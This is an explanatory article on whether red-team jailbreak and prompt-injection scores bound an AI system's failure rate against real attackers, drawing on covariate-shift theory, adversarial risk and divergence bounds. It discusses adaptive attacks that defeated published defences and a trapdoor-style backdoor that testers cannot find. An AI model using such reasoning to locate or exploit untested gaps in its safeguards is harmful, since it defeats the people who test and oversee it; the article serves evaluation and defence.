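# Do safety evaluations predict robustness to attackers in deployment? What distribution-shift theory and reliable learning show

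## What a red-team score measures and what a deployer needs to know

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before hostile people do. In AI, the testers may be people or other AI models. They send the system inputs meant to make it do something its developer has prohibited, such as explaining how to build a weapon or sending a user's private files to a stranger. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to bypass its restrictions. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model reads while working for somebody else, such as hidden text on a web page.

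Red teams can describe what went wrong, but increasingly they also report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the harmful output, as scored by a stated judge. Developers publish such results when they release a model. Prompt injections against browser agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.1.

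A deployer (whoever releases the system or builds a product on it) needs to know how often the system will fail on attacks that other people choose after release. Whether the test result bounds or predicts that failure rate depends on how the attacks in the test relate to those later attacks.

### What the score estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the attack success rate with the survival rate in a drug trial. The survival rate is measured among the trial's participants, and doctors care about it because it estimates survival in a wider population. An attack success rate is also an estimate, but what it estimates is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under (their knowledge of the system, their tools and the number of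 tries they get).

The number of tries alone can raise a measured success rate from near 0% to near 100%. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and, without adding any jailbreak, sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open model. They counted a prompt as a success if the judge flagged any of its answers, and 83% of the prompts succeeded. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, with about as many tries and a similar judge.

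The judge, often another language model, also makes mistakes. Suppose it catches a share TPR of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones. If the true rate is $R$, the score will average $\text{TPR} \cdot R + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - R)$. When failures are rare enough, most flags are false alarms. For example, if a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and flags 2% of harmless ones, a true rate of 1.25% produces an average score of 3.1%.

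A red-team score also depends on the choice of attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement, contrasts fifty testers who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single kind. The larger group covers more kinds of attack, while the experts find harder ones. Developers also combine attacks from different sources. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and added new automated attacks. In another evaluation, it used challenging requests from production traffic and human red teamers. A VentureBeat comparison in June 2026 found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI had published a single score on known attacks.

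These choices matter because some attacks work much better than others. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the paper's strongest method, a tree search that revises its prompts as it goes, succeeded on 11.5% of the requests, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Any average over the families therefore depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind the testers ran.

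### Notation and a running example

Take one fixed system. Let $x$ stand for an input, including everything the system reads before it acts: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any web pages. The failure function $h(x)$ is the probability that the system gives a harmful output on $x$. The evaluation distribution, $P_{\text{eval}}$, is the distribution from which the testers draw their attacks. The deployment distribution, $P_{\text{dep}}$, is the distribution of inputs that the released system receives, here the one an attacker chooses. The two failure rates are averages of the same function over different inputs:

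$$R_{\text{eval}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{eval}}}[h(x)], \qquad R_{\text{dep}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{dep}}}[h(x)].$$

Testing estimates $R_{\text{eval}}$. The deployer needs $R_{\text{dep}}$, or at least an upper limit on it.

Suppose every attack belongs to one of four families: plain requests, role-play, encoded text, and long conversations that approach the harmful request step by step. The red team spends most of its effort on plain requests.

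| Family | Test weight | Failure rate | Contribution to $R_{\text{eval}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.45% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60% |
| All | 1.00 | | 1.25% |

The failure rate on the test is 1.25%, but an attacker who uses only family 4 succeeds 60% of the time. Both rates are correct, and more testing of the same kind would only confirm the 1.25%.

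### Three gaps between test and deployment

Three different things can separate the measured number from the one the deployer needs, and they call for different remedies.

One source of error is too small a sample, which can make a score misleading even if attackers draw from exactly the same distribution as the testers. In the example, a red team that draws 100 attacks has a 37% chance of drawing none from family 4 and a 28% chance of seeing no failures. Standard confidence bounds account for this error if the tests are independent of each other.

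Another is a different mix of inputs. Suppose the real attackers know nothing about the red team but have different habits, so that the four families arrive with weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The failure rate is then 7.3%, nearly six times the measured rate, even though the system fails as often on each family as before. More samples from $P_{\text{eval}}$ would not close this gap, but a deployer who learns the weights under $P_{\text{dep}}$ can recompute the average from the existing test results.

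Some evidence suggests that public test sets differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two popular benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that this is weaker evidence about real attacks than it seems, because the real queries were mostly innocent. A benchmark of attacks should differ from innocent queries, and it could still resemble what attackers send.

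The remaining gap comes from attackers who choose inputs after studying the system. Here too $P_{\text{dep}}$ differs from $P_{\text{eval}}$, but now $P_{\text{dep}}$ depends on the system. An attacker who tries a few prompts from each family will soon notice that family 4 works, and if tries are independent, three from that family give a 94% chance of at least one success. Reweighting by last month's traffic fails here because the traffic changes whenever the system does.

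Suppose the developer can completely fix either families 2 and 3 or family 4. Fixing families 2 and 3 lowers $R_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.60%, but the attacker still succeeds 60% of the time by using family 4. Fixing family 4 lowers $R_{\text{eval}}$ only to 0.65%, but the attacker's best remaining choice is family 3, which succeeds 5% of the time. The first repair gives a slightly better test score but does nothing against a studious attacker, because $R_{\text{eval}}$ weights each family by how often the testers used it, whereas the attacker uses whichever family works best.

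In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods tuned to each defence. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### Covariate shift and VC dimension

Much of the relevant theory comes from the study of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories.

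In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label or outcome for each input stays the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019. It may miss the signs of COVID-19, because no scan in its training data showed them. The scans have changed, but the definition of an abnormal scan has not. In the notation above, the move from test to deployment is a covariate shift as long as $h$ stays fixed, as it does in the four-family example. $h$ does not stay fixed if the developer updates the model after the test, or if a new law or policy changes which outputs count as harmful.

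The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how rich a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Take the class of intervals on a line, where each classifier marks points inside its interval as harmful and points outside as harmless. For any two points, there are intervals that contain both, neither, only the first, and only the second. But for any three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so intervals have VC dimension 2.

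The VC dimension determines how much data a learner needs. Suppose a developer trains a filter on $n$ labelled requests, and some rule in a class of VC dimension $d$ labels every request correctly. If future requests come from the same distribution as the training requests, a learner that picks a rule consistent with its data has an error rate of about $d/n$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $d = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is around 1%.

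This guarantee fails under covariate shift, even for intervals. If all the training points lie between 0 and 1 and all of them are harmful, the data don't determine whether the true interval ends at 1.1 or at 50, and an attacker can send only points near 5. A filter can also fail where training data are plentiful. With a 1% error rate, it still misclassifies some inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that an adversary who finds one can keep sending it.

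### Two meanings of adversarial risk

Theorists call the failure rate in the presence of an attacker "adversarial risk", but they differ on what the attacker can do. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, found no agreed definition even for simple classification problems. For the deployer's question, the main difference is whether the attacker changes each input slightly or chooses the whole distribution.

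In the usual meaning, nature or an ordinary user supplies an input $x$, and the attacker may replace it with the worst one in a permitted set $N(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{eval}}}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N(x)} h(x')\Big].$$

The symbol $\sup$ stands for the largest value, or the limit the values approach. For images, $N(x)$ typically contains all pictures that differ from $x$ by at most a small amount in every pixel. For prompts, a natural choice is every rewording that keeps the meaning, but according to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, such a set is much harder to define than a limit on pixels.

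Researchers can rarely compute the worst case exactly, so they run a particular attack and report how often it succeeds. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an attack that misses the worst input can only make the system look safer than it is. They re-tested a defence for image classifiers that had kept 75% accuracy under the attack used to evaluate it. A stronger search within the same permitted set reduced the accuracy to zero.

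In the broader meaning, the attacker picks a distribution $Q$ from a permitted collection $\mathcal{U}$, and the risk is the worst average:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[h(x)].$$

Adversarial risk can equal the worst-case risk over a set of distributions $\mathcal{U}$. If the attacker replaces every input with its worst permitted neighbour, the replaced inputs form a new distribution, and the ordinary failure rate on it equals the adversarial risk on the original. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) states this as a lemma and shows that the new distribution stays within a fixed distance of the original. Pydi and Jog give conditions under which the two definitions agree exactly when $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all distributions reachable from the original without moving any probability further than a set distance.

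For larger collections the two risks can differ widely, as the running example shows. Suppose the permitted changes are rewordings within a family, and every request in families 2, 3 and 4 has some rewording that always works. The input-by-input risk is $0.20 + 0.09 + 0.01$, or 30%, because the attacker must keep the testers' mix of families. An attacker who may choose any distribution sends only those rewordings and succeeds every time. Jailbreakers are usually closer to the second attacker, since they choose their own requests and aren't limited to slightly altering a given one. Image spammers behave similarly. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of real explicit images that had got past detectors, in which the spammers used conspicuous tricks such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture. From here on, "adversarial risk" means the input-by-input risk unless stated otherwise.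 *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) gives guarantees for altered inputs, for changed distributions, and for both at once.

### Guarantees over a neighbourhood of distributions

A range of restricted attackers lies between one who must copy the testers and one who may do anything. Robust statistics, the study of how to estimate quantities from partly corrupted data, supplied an early way to describe them. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) traces the field to the work of John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s. In Huber's contamination model, a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the data comes from the distribution of interest and a share $\varepsilon$ comes from a distribution the statistician assumes nothing about. A good estimator has to work for the whole neighbourhood of distributions that have this form.

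Another neighbourhood, Huber's model, allows arbitrary changes to a small fraction of the points. A Wasserstein neighbourhood allows every point to change but limits the average distance they move, as *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) explains.

Huber's problem and the deployer's differ in timing. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, observe that in classical robust statistics the data are corrupted before the statistician decides anything, and the statistician tries to undo the corruption. In distributionally robust optimisation, a younger field that also works with neighbourhoods, the distribution shifts after the decision, so the decision has to prepare for the worst distribution in the neighbourhood. A deployer faces this second problem, since the red team's data may be perfectly clean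 but the distribution shifts after release.

Huber's neighbourhood still gives a simple bound for deployment. If at most 5% of incoming attacks come from a new source ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) and the rest follow $P_{\text{eval}}$, the failure rate in the example is at most $0.95 \times 1.25\% + 5\%$, about 6.2%, whatever the new attacks are. But the attacker who uses only family 4 sends nothing from the other three families, so only $\varepsilon = 1$ covers that case, and the bound is then 100%. A useful guarantee needs a linking assumption, one that ties $P_{\text{dep}}$ to $P_{\text{eval}}$ closely enough for a result on one to carry over to the other.

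## Proofs that a test cannot bound an unrestricted attacker

Several proofs show that a guarantee about deployment needs an assumption linking the test to deployment. Their set-ups differ, and not all of them match a red team's position.

### Failures where the testers never look

Without a linking assumption, a perfect test score is compatible with a system that fails on almost every attack after release. Kaur shows this with a short counterexample. Suppose the system fails on every input in some set $A$ and on no others. Then

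$$R_{\text{eval}} = P_{\text{eval}}(A), \qquad R_{\text{dep}} = P_{\text{dep}}(A).$$

Nothing ties the two probabilities together, so $P_{\text{eval}}(A)$ can be tiny while $P_{\text{dep}}(A)$ is close to 1.

A tester might promise that $R_{\text{dep}}$ is at most 50% after 1,000 tests without a failure. Suppose the system fails exactly on the inputs in $A$, with $P_{\text{eval}}(A) = 0.00001$ and $P_{\text{dep}}(A) = 0.99$. All 1,000 tests miss $A$ with probability $0.99999^{1000}$, or about 99%, and the promise is then false. Running more tests doesn't fix this, because for any number of tests, $P_{\text{eval}}(A)$ can be so small that they will probably all miss $A$. Raising the 50% bound doesn't fix it either, unless the tester raises it to 100%.

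We can add a fifth family of attacks to the running example, consisting of requests in a language that no tester speaks. This family has zero weight in the test, and the system always fails on it. $R_{\text{eval}}$ stays at 1.25% however long the testing goes on, but an attacker who speaks the language succeeds every time.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong an estimate of $R_{\text{dep}}$ must be in such cases. Compare two systems that behave identically outside $A$. One is safe, and the other has a failure rate that is higher by $L$ inside $A$. Each draw from $P_{\text{eval}}$ lands in $A$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and each draw from $P_{\text{dep}}$ with probability $\delta$. If all of the tester's $m$ draws miss $A$, the two systems produce the same results and the tester has to give both the same estimate, although their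 true failure rates in deployment differ by $\delta L$. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two systems, the average error of any estimate is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = L = 1$, that is 23 percentage points. The gap can arise without a hostile person, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

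Red teams can adapt their tests instead of drawing inputs from a fixed distribution. For example, they can follow up a near miss or drop an approach that isn't working. Srivastava also proves a bound for testers who choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. In this construction, a random function scatters the failures by putting each input in $A$ with probability $\varepsilon$, so the earlier answers don't help the tester decide where to look next. Whatever the tester's strategy, $m$ queries reach $A$ with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, and the average error is at least $(\varepsilon L/4)(1 - m\varepsilon)$.

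This bound is far weaker. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it never exceeds 0.0025 percentage points, because scattered failures are as hard for an attacker to find as for a tester. Any $P_{\text{dep}}$ chosen without knowledge of $A$ also assigns $A$ probability $\varepsilon$ on average. An attacker can do much better than an adaptive tester only by knowing something the tester doesn't.

Srivastava constructs such a case with a trapdoor function, which is practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The system misbehaves only when one half of the input is the function's output for the other half. A key holder can produce such inputs at will, while a tester with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding one. The result fails if the tester can run the function forwards. This describes a planted backdoor quite well. Ordinary jailbreakers have no key, but they can learn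 from their attempts, and together they may make far more attempts than the red team did. Suppose failures are scattered among prompts at a rate of $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. A red team that tries 10,000 prompts has at most a 10% chance of finding one. If the public tries a million, the chance that somebody finds one is over 99.99%.

### Repeating a single error

The remark by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can keep sending one failing input has a simple mathematical form. Let $x^*$ be an input with $h(x^*) = 1$, and let $P_{\text{dep}}$ be the distribution that always produces $x^*$. Then $R_{\text{dep}} = 1$, however rare $x^*$ was in the test. More generally, the worst that an unrestricted attacker can achieve is

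$$\sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[h(x)] = \sup_{x} h(x),$$

because an average can't exceed the largest value, and an attacker who sends only the worst input reaches that value or comes arbitrarily close to it.

More training data shrinks the set of errors, but the right-hand side doesn't fall to zero until every error is gone. Once the attacker has found an error, a filter that is wrong on 0.001% of test inputs does no better than one that is wrong on 1%.

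Language models complicate this slightly because their answers vary from one try to the next. If the worst prompt succeeds 5% of the time, that rate limits a spammer who needs thousands of successes, but someone who wants a single set of instructions for a weapon can keep trying.

Repetition works only while the system stays the same. An operator who notices a thousand copies of one prompt can block it. But Goldwasser and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate on inputs near an error, and a block on exact copies would miss those. (Their own way round the argument is a classifier that may abstain after it has seen the inputs that arrive in deployment.)

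The formula also doesn't account for how hard $x^*$ is to find, because it takes the worst case over all distributions, including ones that no real person could produce. If the only failing inputs were those behind Srivastava's trapdoor, $\sup_x h(x)$ would be 1, but attackers without the key still wouldn't find those inputs. So the repetition argument shows that a low average can't bound an unrestricted attacker, but predicting whether real attackers will succeed also requires an estimate of how much they will search.

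### Labels that the data do not determine

After release, an operator can see the inputs that arrive but often can't tell which of the system's answers were wrong. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves when a classifier's accuracy on new inputs can be determined without their correct labels. Suppose the operator has complete knowledge of the labelled test distribution and of the new distribution of inputs. Even then, the operator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible labelling of them.

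If only one labelling fits what the operator knows, the operator can use it to count the classifier's errors. Suppose instead that two labellings, $g$ and $g'$, both fit but disagree on some inputs that arrive. A classifier that contradicts $g$ on those inputs must agree with $g'$ there, because there are only two labels, so its error rate is higher if $g$ is the truth. The operator has the same information in both cases, so any calculation gives the same error rate for both and is wrong in at least one.

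The proof allows any choice of classifier. For some classifiers, two labellings might happen to give the same error rate, and the operator could then know the accuracy without knowing the labels. But a method meant to work for every classifier can't rely on this coincidence.

An estimate of a filter's error rate after release depends on what kind of shift is assumed. Suppose a filter flags every request that contains a suspicious keyword. In the labelled data, half the requests are harmful, and the keyword appears in 90% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, so the filter's error rate is 20%. After release, the share of requests with the keyword rises from 60% to 84%. Under covariate shift, requests with and without the keyword are each as likely to be harmful as before, and the error rate is 23%. Under label shift, the keyword is as common among harmful and harmless requests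 as before, but more requests are harmful, and the error rate is 12%. The operator sees 84% in both cases and cannot tell from that figure which error rate is correct. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

A developer might try to retrain the filter for the new inputs instead. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when a learner can succeed at this with labelled examples from the old distribution and only unlabelled examples from the new one. They considered three assumptions:

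- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes but each input's label doesn't.
- Similar inputs: if two classifiers in the learner's class disagree on some set of inputs, that set has nearly the same probability under both distributions.
- A good joint classifier: some classifier in the class has a low error rate on both distributions.

Covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only one of the other two conditions, similar inputs or a good joint classifier. Those two conditions together do guarantee it, as earlier work had shown, which makes covariate shift redundant when both hold. This is a problem for the many methods that rely mainly on covariate shift.

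Ben-David and colleagues use alternating points on a line to show that covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough to guarantee accuracy on new inputs. In an example with twelve points, numbered 0 to 11, the training examples fall on the odd-numbered points and are all harmless, while the new inputs fall on the even-numbered points. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each distribution because the points alternate, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows. The even-numbered points may all be harmful or all be harmless. Covariate shift holds either way, since no point belongs to both distributions. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so its classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 1. The classifier is therefore wrong on at least half of the new inputs in at least one case.

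The proof for covariate shift with a good joint classifier puts the alternating points in a short stretch at the end of the line and most of the training examples elsewhere. The new inputs all fall in the short stretch. Whatever their labels, some classifier gets them right and makes few mistakes on the training examples, but the learner can't tell which one.

These examples keep the two distributions apart, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every point a very small probability under both distributions would not change the outcome. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. For language models, that set contains every text that fits in the context window.

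### Missing labels and a missing attacker

A red team can submit any prompt before release and judge the answer, but it doesn't know which prompts attackers will send. Ben-David's learner has nearly the opposite problem, since it knows which inputs to expect but can't get their labels.

Being able to ask for labels removes much of the difficulty. In the example with twelve points, labelling one even-numbered point reveals whether all the even-numbered points are harmful. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the straightforward way to measure accuracy on a new distribution is to label examples from it, but they look for alternatives because labelling is slow and expensive, especially if the distribution keeps changing. If a deployer somehow had 300 prompts drawn from $P_{\text{dep}}$, the theorems about missing labels wouldn't apply, because testers could run and judge every prompt. A measured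 failure rate of 7% would then have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Labels can still be wrong or unavailable. Automated judges make mistakes, and testers may be unable to tell whether a recipe for a dangerous chemical would work. Garg's result also applies directly to an operator who monitors traffic after release without checking the answers. But these problems shrink as the operator spends more on checking.

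Ignorance of $P_{\text{dep}}$ doesn't shrink in the same way. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, point out that if the test and deployment distributions have no inputs in common, nobody can estimate the deployment average from the test results, even with exact knowledge of both distributions. A red team that knew $P_{\text{dep}}$ could avoid this problem by testing on inputs drawn from it. Without that knowledge, the team doesn't know which inputs to test. Access to the system's internals doesn't remove the need for information about $P_{\text{dep}}$. Srivastava's method estimates deployment risk with a probe that reads the internals for signs of the hidden trigger, but it also requires samples from $P_{\text{dep}}$.

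Garg's operator and Ben-David's learner also both face a new distribution that stays fixed. If attackers react to the system, even 300 genuine prompts would soon be out of date.

Against an unrestricted attacker, the unseen region and repetition are the more serious obstacles. Testers could overcome both by querying every possible input, because they would then know $\sup_x h(x)$, which bounds every attacker, but they can query only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

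### What structure would have to be shown

These proofs consider every possible set of failures. For any test, they show that there is some system on which it would give a wrong result. They don't show that the particular system being tested is like that, and real failures may follow patterns that a good test can detect. Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive testers do better than blind ones on systems that aren't the worst case.

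There is some evidence for such patterns when nobody is attacking. Despite their own impossibility result, Garg and colleagues built a method that predicts accuracy from unlabelled inputs. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled examples below it matches the classifier's error rate. The share of new inputs below that threshold is then the predicted error rate on the new data. On various image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But an attacker could easily defeat it by using only inputs that the classifier gets wrong with confidence above the threshold, because the method would then predict an error rate of zero.

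Adil and Błasiok observe that a solution has to assume some regularity in either the unknown function or the two distributions. For a deployer, this means assuming something about how the system fails or about what attackers do.

It would help to know that the system's weaknesses are never very small. Suppose every weakness an attacker could exploit makes up at least 0.1% of $P_{\text{eval}}$, and the system always fails there. By Srivastava's calculation, 2,996 independent tests then have a 95% chance of hitting any given weakness. This assumption directly rules out the unseen region, but it is a strong one because the testers have to establish it even for weaknesses they haven't thought of.

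Another possibility is that similar inputs have similar outcomes. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a "cluster assumption", under which examples with the same label lie close together, and few examples lie between clusters with different labels. If prompts were arranged this way, a few tests in each cluster would cover the rest, but the evidence from language models is not encouraging. Kaur distinguishes between a model that refuses particular wordings and one that reliably avoids the harm itself, and cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. Kaur recommends that developers report how consistent a model is across rewordings and how much attack success differs between known and new families of attack.

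The study of explicit images that Goldwasser and colleagues cite found seven main types of visible distortion and suggested that the spammers probably worked from a fixed set of tricks rather than computing an optimal change for each image. If that were true of jailbreakers, a red team could test every trick on the list. But the study dates from 2019 and concerns image filters, and people have little reason to invent new tricks while the old ones still work. A deployer relying on such a list would have to show that attackers won't invent new tricks once a defence blocks the old ones.

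Any such claim has to hold for untested inputs, and more tests of the same kind can't establish that. By the same reasoning as in Kaur's counterexample, a model might be perfectly consistent across rewordings of the tested prompts but inconsistent on other prompts. Some of the evidence has to come from other sources, such as attacks devised by people who had no part in the original test, or knowledge of how the system works.

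A mathematical proof would be the strongest support for a claim that a system is safe. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) argues that testing cannot assure safety but a finite proof can, because a proof can establish a statement about all inputs without listing them. Engineers already use such proofs for some software. The guarantee depends on several conditions, including the soundness of the program that checks the proof. The paper recommends designing a system from the start so that its safety can be proved before release, but developers don't build large language models this way.

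Claims about attackers need data on real attacks, but such data is scarce. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

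## Bounds that hold when the shift is limited

A test result carries over to deployment if there is a limit on how far $P_{\text{dep}}$ can move from $P_{\text{eval}}$. Theorists measure that distance in several ways, and each gives an upper bound on $R_{\text{dep}}$ in terms of $R_{\text{eval}}$. These bounds assume that $h$ stays fixed and only the mix of inputs changes.

### A cap on the density ratio

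The density ratio of an input is how many times more likely it is in deployment than in the test:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{dep}}(x)}{P_{\text{eval}}(x)}.$$

If no input has a density ratio above $C$, then

$$R_{\text{dep}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{eval}}}[w(x)\,h(x)] \le C \cdot R_{\text{eval}}.$$

Suppose attackers use each failing family in the running example twice as often as the testers did. The weights become 0.40, 0.40, 0.18 and 0.02, and the failure rate is $0.40 \times 0.01 + 0.18 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.60$, or 2.5%. This equals the bound with $C = 2$.

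For larger $C$ the bound can overshoot, because the weights have to add up to 1 and attackers can't multiply every failing family by $C$. The best they can do is start with the inputs that fail most often, use each of them $C$ times as often as the testers did, and stop when the weights reach 1. The inputs they use then make up a share $1/C$ of the test distribution. So the exact worst case is the mean failure rate over the worst $1/C$ of $P_{\text{eval}}$, which Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, write in the form

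$$\min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{eval}}}\big[\max(h(x) - \eta,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the failure rate at the edge of the worst share. The average failure rate within that share is the quantity investors call conditional value at risk, which they use for the average loss in their worst scenarios.

| Cap $C$ | Worst share of the test | $C \cdot R_{\text{eval}}$ | Exact worst case |
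|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 125% | 60% |

At $C = 10$, the worst tenth of the test consists of families 3 and 4, and the mean is $(0.09 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.60)/0.10$. At $C = 100$, only family 4 is left. The simple bound is then useless because it exceeds 100%, but the exact worst case is 60%.

Li and colleagues asked instead how badly a model can perform on any subgroup that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The answer is the same, with $C = 1/\alpha$. They also suggest fixing the highest acceptable failure rate and finding how small a subgroup can get before it might exceed that rate. If the deployer in the example accepts 10%, the smallest safe share is 10.6%, which corresponds to $C \approx 9.5$. The deployer can work this out before release without knowing anything about attackers, but still won't know whether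 attackers will stay within 9.5 times the testers' weights.

These figures apply when every prompt in a family is equally likely to work. Suppose instead that each prompt either always works or never does. The working prompts then make up 1.25% of the test distribution, and an attacker with $C = 80$ can send only those and succeed every time. In that case, an attacker can reach the bound $C \cdot R_{\text{eval}}$ exactly, up to 100%. In the method of Li and colleagues, the evaluator makes a similar choice when picking the attributes that define a subgroup. Coarse attributes, such as the family of an attack, protect only against changes in the mix of families. Finer attributes protect against more kinds of shift, but the evaluator must estimate the failure rate for many more kinds of input.

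Sampling error also grows with $C$. If the tests establish only that $R_{\text{eval}}$ is below 2%, a cap of 2 gives a limit of 4%. The exact worst case at $C = 100$ depends on the worst 1% of the test, or about ten attacks in a test of 1,000.

### Total variation, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler

A single attack family that the evaluation underuses can push the density ratio above a cap. Limits on other measures, which summarise the whole shift in one number, are easier to satisfy but give weaker bounds.

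The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. In the doubling example, attackers take a weight of 0.30 away from family 1 and spread it over the others, so the distance is 0.30. Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1,

$$R_{\text{dep}} \le R_{\text{eval}} + \text{TV}(P_{\text{dep}}, P_{\text{eval}}),$$

which gives 31%. This allows for the possibility that all the weight that moved went from inputs that never fail to inputs that always do.

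The chi-squared divergence averages the squared departure of the density ratio from 1:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{eval}}}\big[(w(x) - 1)^2\big].$$

In the example this is $0.129 + 0.200 + 0.090 + 0.010 = 0.429$. The difference between the two failure rates is the average of $(w - 1)(h - R_{\text{eval}})$ over the test distribution, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$R_{\text{dep}} \le R_{\text{eval}} + \sqrt{\chi^2 \cdot \text{Var}_{\text{eval}}(h)}.$$

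A deployer who knows only the overall failure rate can replace the variance with its upper limit, $R_{\text{eval}}(1 - R_{\text{eval}})$. The bound is then $0.0125 + \sqrt{0.429 \times 0.0123}$, or about 8.5%.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the deployment distribution. Here it is $0.40 \ln(0.40/0.70) + 0.60 \ln 2 = 0.192$. To get a bound from it, sort everything that happens into two outcomes, failure and no failure. Sorting can't increase the divergence, so $R_{\text{dep}}$ must satisfy

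$$R_{\text{dep}} \ln\frac{R_{\text{dep}}}{R_{\text{eval}}} + (1 - R_{\text{dep}}) \ln\frac{1 - R_{\text{dep}}}{1 - R_{\text{eval}}} \le 0.192.$$

The largest rate that does is about 13%.

All these numbers describe one attacker, who succeeds 2.5% of the time. The bounds differ because they have to cover every other attacker at the same distance, and some of those do better. If the deployer knows the failure rate of each family, and attackers choose prompts within a family as the testers did, it is possible to work out how much better:

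| Measure | Size of the shift | Bound from $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone | Worst case given the family rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chi-squared | 0.429 | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.192 | 13% | 7.8% |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 31% | 19% |

The most harmful attacker within the chi-squared limit uses family 4 about 7 times as often as the testers did. The figure rises to about 12 times under the KL limit and 31 times under the total variation limit.

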